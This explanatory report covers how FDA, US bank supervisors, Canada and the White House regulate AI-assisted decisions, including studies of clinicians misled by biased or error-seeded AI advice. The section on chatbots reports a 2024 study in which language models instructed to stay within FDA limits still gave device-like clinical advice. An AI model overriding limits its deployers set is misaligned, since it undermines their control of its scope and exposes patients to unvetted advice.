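Separate policies exempt some lower-risk patient software from FDA enforcement of device rules. Drafts of the guidance had proposed similar leniency for certain decision support software aimed at consumers, but the agency left it out in 2022 and did not restore it in 2026, Covington reports. Developers of symptom checkers and health chatbots therefore got no new clarity on how device rules apply to their products.

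### Whether clinicians who can review do so

The exemption works as a safeguard only if clinicians use the information to catch bad advice. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 saw an AI system's predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions without explanations. Each clinician reviewed nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

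A standard model's predictions, shown with explanations, raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that accuracy still fell by about nine points when the biased models came with explanations.

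The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that some of the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians could see that the software was using the wrong information, but this did not restore their accuracy.

Experience helps clinicians catch wrong recommendations, although perhaps less than the FDA's trust in professionals suggests. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced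 radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

Software like that in these two experiments would be a device anyway, because it analyses images. Tests of language models that give advice in text are closer to what the exemption covers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

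The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* estimates the difference at 14 points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 20. The advice contained errors in only half of the second group's cases, so if scores on the other cases were unaffected, scores on the cases with flawed advice fell by about 28 points.

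The physicians reviewed the advice under favourable conditions. They had recent training, other diagnostic resources and an average of 12.5 minutes per case, so urgency alone does not explain why they accepted bad advice. ChatGPT-4o's age matters little because the researchers chose the errors. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether physicians would have done better or worse without advice.

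Spoken advice may be harder to review. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from 2026, tested a system that made suggestions while the physician was still gathering information, and found a sign of over-reliance. A physician at that stage may not yet have an independent opinion to compare with the software's suggestions.

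Results from real clinics are more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the physicians were not simply copying the chatbot, but weaker evidence that they would have caught its mistakes. The researchers planted no mistakes, and a few changed decisions might not show up in an overall comparison.

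Clinicians can also fail to use good advice, and a doctor who rejects every recommendation is no better at review than one who accepts them all. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a vignette trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself.

### Is a language model's explanation the basis of its advice

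A program that applies a published guideline can show the guideline and the patient data that triggered each rule. A language model can produce a clear explanation, but that explanation may not describe what led to the recommendation. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) argues that such models fail the FDA's fourth condition because their recommendations come from a long series of probability calculations that no clinician can usefully inspect, and their explanations are just more output. The paper adds that a model may invent a citation, or cite a real study for a claim it does not support.

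A reasonable reply is that a doctor can check whether a model's stated reasons are true and whether they support its recommendation, however the model reached it. The same applies to advice from a colleague, who may have recognised the illness first and found reasons afterwards. If a model recommends an antibiotic and cites the patient's allergy and a current guideline, the doctor can look up both.

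A doctor who checks a model's stated reasons can catch errors in them, but is much less likely to notice facts the model left out. For example, a model might recommend an antibiotic without accounting for a kidney problem recorded in an old letter. Every reason it gives for the antibiotic may be correct, and a doctor who checks only those reasons will approve the wrong dose.

The FDA's examples seem to require more than a plausible justification. The mammogram program failed partly because the doctor could not see "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". A language model can list variables after making a recommendation, but they may not be the ones that influenced it. But the agency has not ruled out language models, since the 2026 guidance accepts a summary of the general approach as part of the disclosure and mentions AI techniques as one possible approach. A developer could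 strengthen its case by having ordinary software retrieve the guideline and the patient data and show both beside the model's answer.

Even a good explanation would not guarantee that clinicians review a recommendation well. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the areas that influenced the prediction raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

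### Chatbots that go beyond their intended use

The four conditions refer to what a developer intends, but a general chatbot will answer questions its developer never planned for. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) instructed two popular language models to stay within the FDA's limits for software that is not a device. The models still readily gave device-like advice in a range of scenarios. At the time, the FDA had not authorised any language model for clinical decision support.

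Newer models may follow such instructions better, but the legal difficulty remains. A doctor can ask the same reference chatbot about drug interactions and about a collapsing patient. The consultancy Hardian Health, in *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, says it is unclear whether broad tools such as OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians, are devices, exempt decision support or neither. Users can ask these tools for a specific diagnosis, and nothing in the products prevents an answer.

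The European Commission's draft guidelines at least address this problem by treating sales material and foreseeable uses as evidence of a chatbot's purpose. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the January revision as a way to promote AI innovation, but the guidance does not explain how it applies to chatbots.

### The case for a lighter rule and the case against

Makary wants to "cut unnecessary regulation" and stay out of the way of tools that doctors find useful. The medical argument for this is that a long review harms patients if it delays a program that would prevent diagnostic errors. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) cites an estimate that these errors kill or permanently disable more than half a million people a year in the United States. Scott Gottlieb, a former commissioner, also warned that developers might deliberately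 limit what their products can do to avoid device rules.

Developers add that the evidence behind the FDA's caution looks thin. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* criticises the agency for still citing only a 2004 paper from an aeronautics institute to support its concern. The criticism of the citation is fair, but newer experiments with clinicians support the concern. They also suggest that the FDA relies too heavily on the distinction between urgent and unhurried decisions, since the physicians in Pakistan were misled when they had time to think.

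Gonzalez and Newberger thought the FDA had been too cautious about low-risk software, but they ask whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety. They are particularly concerned about risk scores and likely diagnoses that nobody has properly validated. The guidance asks developers of exempt software to describe their validation studies, but the FDA does not examine those studies before the software is sold. A busy doctor is poorly placed to check them, and thousands of doctors using the same score would each have to do so separately.

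Congress left one safeguard against dangerous exempt software. After notice and a comment period, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can bring a software function back under device rules by finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The Secretary can do this no matter how clearly the software's recommendations are explained, but someone would first have to trace the harm to software that the FDA may never have reviewed.

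Testing the clinician's review itself would be more direct. The FDA already says that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether they meet the fourth condition. It could ask those developers to plant errors in the recommendations and measure how often clinicians catch them, as the researchers did in Pakistan. That trial used 55 hours of physicians' time on the cases, a modest burden for a product that thousands of doctors may use. The FDA would still have to decide how many missed errors are acceptable, and it would need to know how often the same clinicians make mistakes without the software.

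## Bank model risk guidance: how much depends on the model

The FDA's test depends partly on whether a doctor can check a recommendation about one patient. US bank supervisors instead look at how much of a bank's business depends on a model. They expect closer checks as that amount grows, whether or not an employee opens each applicant's file.

The main document is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April 2026 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The three agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences associated with models". A bank can lose money because its model is wrong, or because it uses a sound model badly. For example, a credit model that works well for salaried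 employees may predict poorly for the self-employed, so a bank that starts using it for both takes on more risk without changing the model.

The guidance mainly addresses losses to the bank. It does not provide applicants with notice, an explanation or an appeal, which they have to seek under other laws.

### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the previous guidance, SR 11-7, in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks relied on models that underestimated how many investments would fail together under stress, and too few independent people challenged those models.

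SR 11-7 defined a model broadly, as a quantitative method that applied statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into estimates. It called for banks to validate their models by examining whether the design made sense, comparing predictions with outcomes, and continuing to monitor the model as conditions changed. For a credit model, comparing predictions with outcomes might show that 5% of a group of borrowers defaulted when the model had predicted 3%.

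The guidance also called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies thought this depended on the experts' incentives, competence and influence. Under the EU guidelines on Article 22, a human reviewer should have similar qualities but looks at one person's case, whereas an expert who finds a fault in the model can get it corrected for every applicant.

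SR 11-7 also called for banks to analyse how often employees overrode a model, and treated frequent overrides as a possible sign that the model needed improvement. Under Article 22, overrides are useful evidence that people really make the decisions, so the records that worry a bank examiner could reassure a data protection authority. Orrick notes that the 2026 guidance no longer contains the detailed discussion of overrides. Banks therefore have less reason to keep a record that would help outsiders study how employees use scores.

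Although SR 11-7 was called guidance, banks often treated it as compulsory. Orrick reports complaints that examiners applied it more prescriptively than the agencies had intended, especially at small community banks. According to American Banker, the Government Accountability Office concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the law that lets Congress review new regulations.

### A narrower definition of a model

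The 2026 guidance covers only "complex" quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories. The agencies dropped "mathematical" theories from the list. They also excluded simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that the agencies also dropped an older test, which required a model to have input, processing and reporting components.

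The lender's points system for income, debts and an agency's score is probably simple arithmetic and not a model if managers chose the points from experience. If statisticians derived the same points from past defaults, the system has a statistical theory behind it and may well be a model. This boundary is awkward because the computer does the same addition and refuses the same applicants in both cases, and the managers' guesses arguably need validation more than the statisticians' estimates do.

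A rule that refuses everyone scoring under 40 is also hard to classify, because the cutoff is a fixed rule even if a statistical model produces the score. A sensible validator would still examine the cutoff as part of how the bank uses the model. But a bank that keeps its scoring model and its refusal rules in separate systems could read the definition as covering only the scoring model.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, so ordinary credit scoring models now come under the general guidance.

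### How a bank judges materiality

A model's materiality depends on its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, and a bank can measure it by the size of the portfolio the model affects. Purpose is a matter of judgment, but the agencies generally consider a model riskier if the bank uses it to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk. A model that calculates how much capital a bank must hold could therefore be material even if few employees see its output.

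Materiality is separate from what the agencies call inherent risk, which comes from the model's complexity, its assumptions and the quality and limits of its data. Overall model risk reflects both, so a good model that a bank relies on for everything can pose more risk than a crude one it hardly uses.

If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may only need to keep the model on a list, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. More material models need "more comprehensive and rigorous oversight". The agencies leave the details to the bank and no longer expect an annual review of every model.

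Portfolio size is a convenient measure of exposure, but it would be the same for the two lending offices compared earlier if their portfolios were similar in size, even though the software changed far more decisions in one than in the other. The definition also refers to the significance of the output, which would allow a bank to treat the offices differently, but the guidance does not call for an estimate of how many decisions the output changed. Portfolio size is a reasonable shortcut for a supervisor, since employees who use a score cautiously today may defer to it next year.

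The bank decides which of its models are material, much as an employer in New York City decides whether its hiring tool is covered. Unlike that employer, a bank that follows the guidance still identifies its immaterial models, so an examiner can question how it classified them.

### One credit model in a pilot and across most loans

Suppose a bank with $50 billion in assets has $20 billion in consumer loans. It tries out a new credit model on a small number of these loans, then uses it for most of its consumer lending. The model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default, but 3% do, and the bank loses 60% of what it lent to each borrower who defaults. If the loans are of similar size, the error costs the bank an extra 0.6% of the amount lent.

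| | Pilot | Most consumer lending |
|---|---|---|
| Loans made using the model | $4 million | $14 billion |
| Share of consumer loans | 0.02% | 70% |
| Extra loss from the error | $24,000 | $84 million |
| Inherent risk of the model | Same | Same |
| Materiality | Probably low | High |
| Suitable oversight | Listing, performance monitoring and a watch for growth | Thorough validation, regular comparison with real defaults, and challenge by independent experts |

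A $200,000 validation would make no financial sense for the pilot but would be cheap for the larger portfolio. The difficulty arises as the pilot grows and nobody reconsiders its classification. The agencies therefore want banks to monitor the conditions under which an immaterial model could become material, and to consider further analysis before putting a model to a new use.

A model's materiality to the bank is a poor guide to how serious a single decision is for the applicant. An applicant whom the model wrongly refuses loses as much in the pilot as in the full programme. The early months may even be worse for applicants, because the bank has the least experience with the model then.

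The standard checks are also better at finding bad loans than wrong refusals. The comparison with real outcomes reveals missed payments, but the selective labels problem hides the refused applicants who would have repaid. A bank could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay, but the guidance does not require this, and the bank bears the cost of any defaults.

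Measuring exposure one bank at a time can hide how widely a model is used. If 200 small banks each lend $50 million using the same vendor's model, the model affects $10 billion of loans, yet each bank may consider its own share modest. The agencies want a bank to consider risks that its models share, such as common data or assumptions, but a small bank has no information about the vendor's other customers.

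The guidance is stricter about bought models than about their combined reach. Vendors may keep their code and data secret, but the agencies still consider it sound practice for a bank to understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance. In OQ's case, lenders generally could not explain the score they had bought. A US bank that follows the guidance should know more, but it records that knowledge in its validation file and does not have to share it with the applicant.

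### Large banks and guidance without penalties

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It can also matter to a smaller bank that uses many complex models or does unusual business. Orrick puts the previous threshold at $1 billion, while Patomak describes the 2011 guidance as applying to all banks. They probably differ because the FDIC added the $1 billion threshold when it adopted the guidance six years later.

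A bank's size is a reasonable guide to the damage its failure could do to the financial system, but a much weaker guide to how it treats applicants. A bank with $25 billion in assets may decide hundreds of thousands of loan applications a year, and an applicant it refuses has as much at stake as one refused by a larger bank.

Even large banks face no direct penalty for ignoring the guidance. It contains no enforceable standards, and the agencies promise that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". According to a footnote, examiners can still respond to violations of law or "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds an unvalidated model behind $14 billion of loans therefore cannot criticize the bank merely for departing from the guidance, but could do so if the bank's practices were unsafe.

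The protection this footnote offers depends on what counts as unsafe. In August 2026 the OCC (2026) announced a final rule on unsafe or unsound practices, issued with the FDIC, as part of an effort to focus on the most significant risks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, warning that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

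### Why the newest systems fall outside

The guidance covers traditional statistical models and AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. Generative AI produces content such as text, and agentic AI plans and carries out a series of actions with limited human input. The only reason the guidance gives for excluding them, in a footnote, is that they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

Under the next sentence of the footnote, a bank is supposed to choose suitable controls for any tool the guidance does not cover, as part of its ordinary risk management. A bank that lets a language model approve loans is therefore still expected to control it, but must decide for itself which tests to run, how often to repeat them and who should challenge the results.

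The exclusion can produce odd results in lending. A conventional statistical model that a bank uses to calculate credit scores comes under the guidance. If the bank replaces it with a language model that produces a score on the same scale from the applicant's bank statements, the guidance no longer applies, even though the new system is used to decide the same $14 billion of loans and is harder to explain.

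The guidance partly covers a mixed system, such as one in which a language model reads payslips and passes the applicant's income to a conventional credit model. The agencies treat the quality of inputs as part of the credit model's inherent risk, so a careful validator would test whether the language model reads the payslips correctly. An applicant has no similar protection if the language model makes the final decision.

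The guidance does not bind banks even where it applies, so excluding these systems removes no enforceable duty. The exclusion mainly leaves banks and examiners without a shared account of good practice for these systems. Banks' legal obligations, including those that protect borrowers, apply whatever technology they use.

### The promised request for information

When the agencies issued the guidance, they planned to publish a request for information "in the near future". It would cover model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic systems. The Daily Record (2026) points out that such a request imposes no rules, but it helps agencies gather views before they decide whether to act.

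The agencies do not appear to have published it by early December 2026, so its questions are still unknown. As of 9 July, it was still only planned, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

This would not be the agencies' first request for information on AI. In March 2021, the same three agencies and two other federal regulators asked how financial institutions managed the risks of AI and what obstacles they faced in developing and adopting it, according to Troutman's *Banking Regulatory Agencies Seek Information on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The agencies have good reason to ask again, because that request came before banks had access to today's language models and agents, but the general subject is not new to them.

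Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes the OCC's observation in the spring that banks may consider using generative and agentic AI more widely "for material financial decisions". The OCC also listed difficulties, including poor explainability, cybersecurity threats and validation methods that are still developing.

### The OCC's framework of November 2026

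The OCC, one of the three agencies, has since gone further. Its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, announced a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of "super intelligence". The term, which follows a recent executive order, is misleading because it covers the technologies usually called AI, including fairly simple ones.

The OCC's framework (2026) applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. It suggests that examiners classify a use by its potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", which seems to mean how much power to act the bank gives the system. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps employees draft internal documents.

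This example fits poorly with the April guidance, under which fixed rules with no underlying statistical, economic or financial theory are not a model. The November approach seems better suited to systems that take actions, because even a short, simple script deserves close attention if it can send payments to the wrong accounts.

The new framework also considers individual customers more explicitly. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the factors for classifying a use include its effect on customers and whether a decision can be reversed. A small pilot that closes customers' accounts could therefore rank as high-risk even though little of the bank's money depends on it. The framework also distinguishes a person who approves an output before the bank uses it from one who monitors the system and can intervene. More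 consequential uses may call for more direct oversight.

But Morrison Foerster adds that the framework creates no requirements or supervisory expectations for banks. It describes what examiners may consider, and banks can use it to guess what examiners will ask. It also comes from only one agency. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and that their umbrella group has published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers for AI. Two banks with the same agent may therefore face different questions depending on who supervises them.

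### Canada and the UK include AI

CRA describes international approaches to model and AI risk as increasingly divergent, and the Canadian and British documents illustrate this. Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it applies from May 2027. Its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning methods, with no exception for generative systems. The guideline covers federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers as well as banks, and the regulator expects them to match their efforts to their size and risks.

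Under E-23, each model gets a risk rating. The rating depends on the size of the portfolio, as in the US, but can also depend on the model's autonomy and its effect on customers. A Canadian bank that replaced its credit model with a language model would therefore rate and review the new model under the same system, and might have to give it a higher risk rating than the old one.

The Bank of England's supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024, takes a similar approach with less emphasis on AI. It applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, which makes it easier to cover a system that writes an assessment instead of calculating a number. The Bank chose not to write a separate principle for AI, but it suggests that banks consider a model's explainability and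 potential bias when they judge its complexity. It also wants banks to consider applying relevant parts of the principles to important rule-based methods that are not models, which the US guidance excludes.

Including AI in the definition of a model does not make AI easy to test. A bank can compare a predicted default rate with actual defaults, but it is less obvious how to validate a written summary of an applicant's finances, or a vendor's language model that changes every few months. The Canadian and British approaches also leave much of this validation work to banks, but they have the advantage that nobody can argue a system is exempt from model risk management because it generates text.

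### Whether the agencies were right to wait

The agencies had some good reasons to wait. SR 11-7 suited models that give the same estimate each time they receive the same data, and even the critical article in American Banker accepts that applying it rigidly to language models was slowing careful use. Another American Banker article, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that the technology is changing too quickly for a fixed framework. The history of SR 11-7 supports this caution, since examiners turned its flexible guidance into something close to a checklist, and a checklist for the language models of 2024 would already be out of date.

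Patrick Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that existing powers may also be enough for now. He says examiners already have some tools to ensure that banks' AI systems operate safely, although the recent guidance set no rules for those systems.

The objection is that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it for the systems that banks understand least. Agents make this worse because one agent's output can become the next one's input, so an early mistake can spread through a process before anyone notices. State attorneys general also want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

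The agencies' reason justifies leaving out detailed validation tests better than it justifies leaving out the systems altogether. A bank can tell that a language model decides 70% of its loans without having a settled method of validating the model. Exposure and purpose do not depend on the technology, and an assistant that only drafts emails would usually have been classed as immaterial. The agencies could have applied the materiality test to generative and agentic AI in April and left the choice of validation tests open. The OCC's framework does something similar, and the OCC plans to update it regularly as the technology changes.

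Examiners have also been asking about these systems without waiting for published guidance. In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three top US regulators were questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether the banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. Regulators can quickly adapt private questions to new technology, but banks that haven't yet received the questions cannot prepare for them, and the public cannot judge whether they are the right questions.

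## Rules for government agencies: seriousness of the decision first

Canada's federal government bases the rules for its own departments on how a system could harm the people it affects, whereas US bank supervisors look mainly at how a faulty model could harm the bank. Almost any influence on an official's decision brings a system under the Canadian rules, and the seriousness of the possible harm then determines how many safeguards the department needs.

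### Canada's wide entrance

Departments have had to comply with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* since April 2020. It covers systems used to make an administrative decision, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, or "a related assessment about a client". To be covered, the technology only has to assist or replace human judgment. New York City's hiring law uses almost the same words but adds "substantially", and most disputes about the law concern that word.

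Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies even if an officer makes the final decision. A system is in scope if it gives the officer a score, a recommendation or just a summary of the client's information. Colorado's act, by contrast, excludes tools that people use solely to summarise information for human review.

Besides AI, the directive covers fixed rules that officials used their own judgment to write. A points system that managers based on experience would therefore be in scope, although it would probably count as simple arithmetic under US bank guidance. The directive does not cover a system that only applies a clear legal requirement, such as a minimum age of 18, or checks that a form is complete.

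The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions. Its main gaps are the Canada Revenue Agency, whose decisions affect nearly every taxpayer, and systems from before April 2020 that departments have not significantly modified.

### From 106 questions to four levels

Before using a system, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The May 2026 version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions that add risk points and 41 about measures to reduce the risk. The risk score, as a percentage of the 169-point maximum, determines the impact level. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for risk-reducing measures, it can deduct 15% from its risk score.

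The level then determines many of the duties. These are some of the main ones in the 2023 version of the directive:

| | Level I (up to 25%) | Level II (26–50%) | Level III (51–75%) | Level IV (76–100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Same as Level III |
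| Human role | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
| Approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

Other duties apply at every level, including testing for bias, monitoring results and telling clients how they can challenge a decision.

This design requires human involvement as a safeguard in serious cases, whereas under Article 22 and California's regulations, human involvement can exempt a decision from the rules. But Green's objection still applies at Levels III and IV, because an officer who must make the final decision may simply accept the recommendation.

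The government amended the directive in June 2025, partly to strengthen transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials. Peer review and human involvement still increase with the level. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the amendments, proposed a notice at every level and a record of each time staff override a system. It also proposed that when a department refuses someone a benefit, it should explain how officers used the output. The department would then have to explain the system's influence after a decision, and could not avoid doing so by arguing that the influence fell below a threshold.

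### Scoring a benefits system

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* cover a machine-learning system that helps staff prioritise Employment Insurance claims for recalculation. The department assessed the system with an earlier version of the tool. From the questionnaire's list of capabilities, it chose a category that includes triage. The system's risk score was 30, which put it at Level I. On the current scale, 30 points would be 18%, also Level I.

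At Level I, the department did not have to get a peer review or give notice. One of its safeguards was that officers would recalculate a claim if the claimant asked about it. But without notice, a claimant whose file was low in the queue might not know they had a reason to ask.

Suppose the department builds a system that recommends whether to approve or refuse a claim. The maximum scores below come from the current tool, but the system's scores are invented.

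| Area | Questions | Maximum | This system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project, such as the reasons for automating | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System, such as its capabilities | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm, such as whether it can explain its outputs | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision, including the line of business | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Impact, such as harm to income and whether it is reversible | 20 | 52 | 30 |
| Data, such as the use of personal information | 16 | 55 | 26 |
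| Total | 65 | 169 | 92 |

The total is 54% of the maximum, so the system is at Level III and a person must make the final decision. The department then answers the questions about risk-reducing measures. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a 2018 paper by the tool's designers, includes an early example, "Do you have a clear audit trail around decisions?" If the department scores at least 62 of the 77 points available, its risk score falls from 92 to about 78, or 46% of the maximum. The system drops to Level II, where under the 2023 rules it could refuse claims on its own.

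The deduction rewards useful work and often does not change a system's level. In one Government of Canada assessment, it lowered the score from 54 to 46, and the system was at Level II. But near a boundary between levels, good record-keeping can remove the requirement for a human decision, even though an audit trail does not make losing a disability benefit any less serious.

The scoring also gives seriousness less weight than the design suggests. The impact and decision areas account for 60 of the 169 points, so a system with the maximum in both and nothing elsewhere would score 36%, which is Level II. Real systems will score points in other areas too, and serious decisions often involve personal data, but the data area alone is worth more than the impact area.

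Departments answer the questions themselves and are instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. A department that knows little about a vendor's training data may therefore get a lower level than one that has investigated and found problems. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, peer reviewers should check the answers and confirm the level, so they could catch this. But Level I systems need no peer review, so if a department's underestimate puts a system at Level I, no peer reviewer has to check it.

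### Published assessments and a partial register

The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, written for a consultation, lists when departments publish the assessments among the challenges and risks. An assessment published after a system starts operating comes too late for anyone outside the department to object before the system affects people.

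By 2024, nearly half of the published assessments concerned systems at the immigration department, IRCC, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. Departments across government had often left early assessments to IT staff, who may know little about human rights or administrative law. IRCC has since involved people from more disciplines. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question, states that nobody had found the department in breach of the directive and that it had published more assessments than any other department. IRCC may automate more decisions than other departments, or it may be more diligent about publishing. The number of assessments doesn't show which is true without a reliable count of the systems that needed one.

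The federal AI Register, published in November 2025, is a step toward such a count. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed the register's 409 systems from 42 institutions and found that 86% were for internal use. Many of these internal tools play no part in decisions about individuals, so not all 409 systems need an assessment. But internal tools can still do harm. A summary that only an officer reads can affect a benefits claim, and the directive covers it.

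Das and colleagues argue that the register presents AI as a set of reliable tools and leaves out the discretion and training that people need to operate them. They studied only the register's descriptions, so they cannot show how officers use the systems. Still, the omission matters to a claimant, who can learn that a system exists but not how much an officer relied on it. The register is also an early version. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, officials assembled it from existing sources such as assessments, parliamentary answers and access-to-information requests, which suggests they had no complete list to start from.

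### The US "principal basis" test

The US government sets a higher threshold for its own agencies. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, reproduced in AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025). Under the memo, AI is "high-impact" if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, or health and safety. As under the EU AI Act, human oversight does not exempt a system from this classification.

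OMB did not define "a principal basis", though the word "a" suggests that a decision can have more than one. If an official gives equal weight to a medical report, a work history and an AI prediction, all three may be principal bases, or none may be. A prediction that usually matters little but decides a close case is even harder to classify.

A list of presumed high-impact uses reduces the uncertainty. It includes deciding benefit claims, assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals and screening applicants for federal jobs. It also includes detecting fraud against government services, whereas Colorado's act and the EU's credit scoring entry leave out fraud detection. If officials conclude that a listed use is not high-impact, they must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary. The EU, by contrast, no longer requires providers to publish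 their grounds for using the Article 6(3) filter.

The introduction to the list refers only to AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision. Read literally, this wording means that the presumption doesn't apply when an agency considers its tool a minor factor, so the agency has nothing to explain. The better reading is that any listed use requires either the safeguards or a written explanation. Otherwise the presumption would establish only that the effects are significant, which is rarely in doubt in decisions such as asylum claims.

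OMB evidently knew that weaker influence can also do harm. The memorandum's section on risk covers AI that "merely informs" a decision, and people who do not realise how much a system influenced them. But these risks alone do not trigger the mandatory safeguards, probably partly because OMB also wanted agencies to adopt AI faster. The White House (2025) presented the new policy as removing "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions". However, Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that the policy kept much of the previous administration's structure and merged two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI.

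### Seven practices, with waivers

An agency with a high-impact system must:

- test it before use;
- complete an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not develop the system must review;
- monitor its performance and any harm;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight;
- offer affected people a timely human review and an appeal, when appropriate;
- give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate.

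Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to put these practices in place, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. This sanction is firmer than Canada's, where the Treasury Board decides what consequences are appropriate. But none of the seven practices requires an agency to tell people beforehand that it uses AI, so people with a right to a review may have no particular reason to request one.

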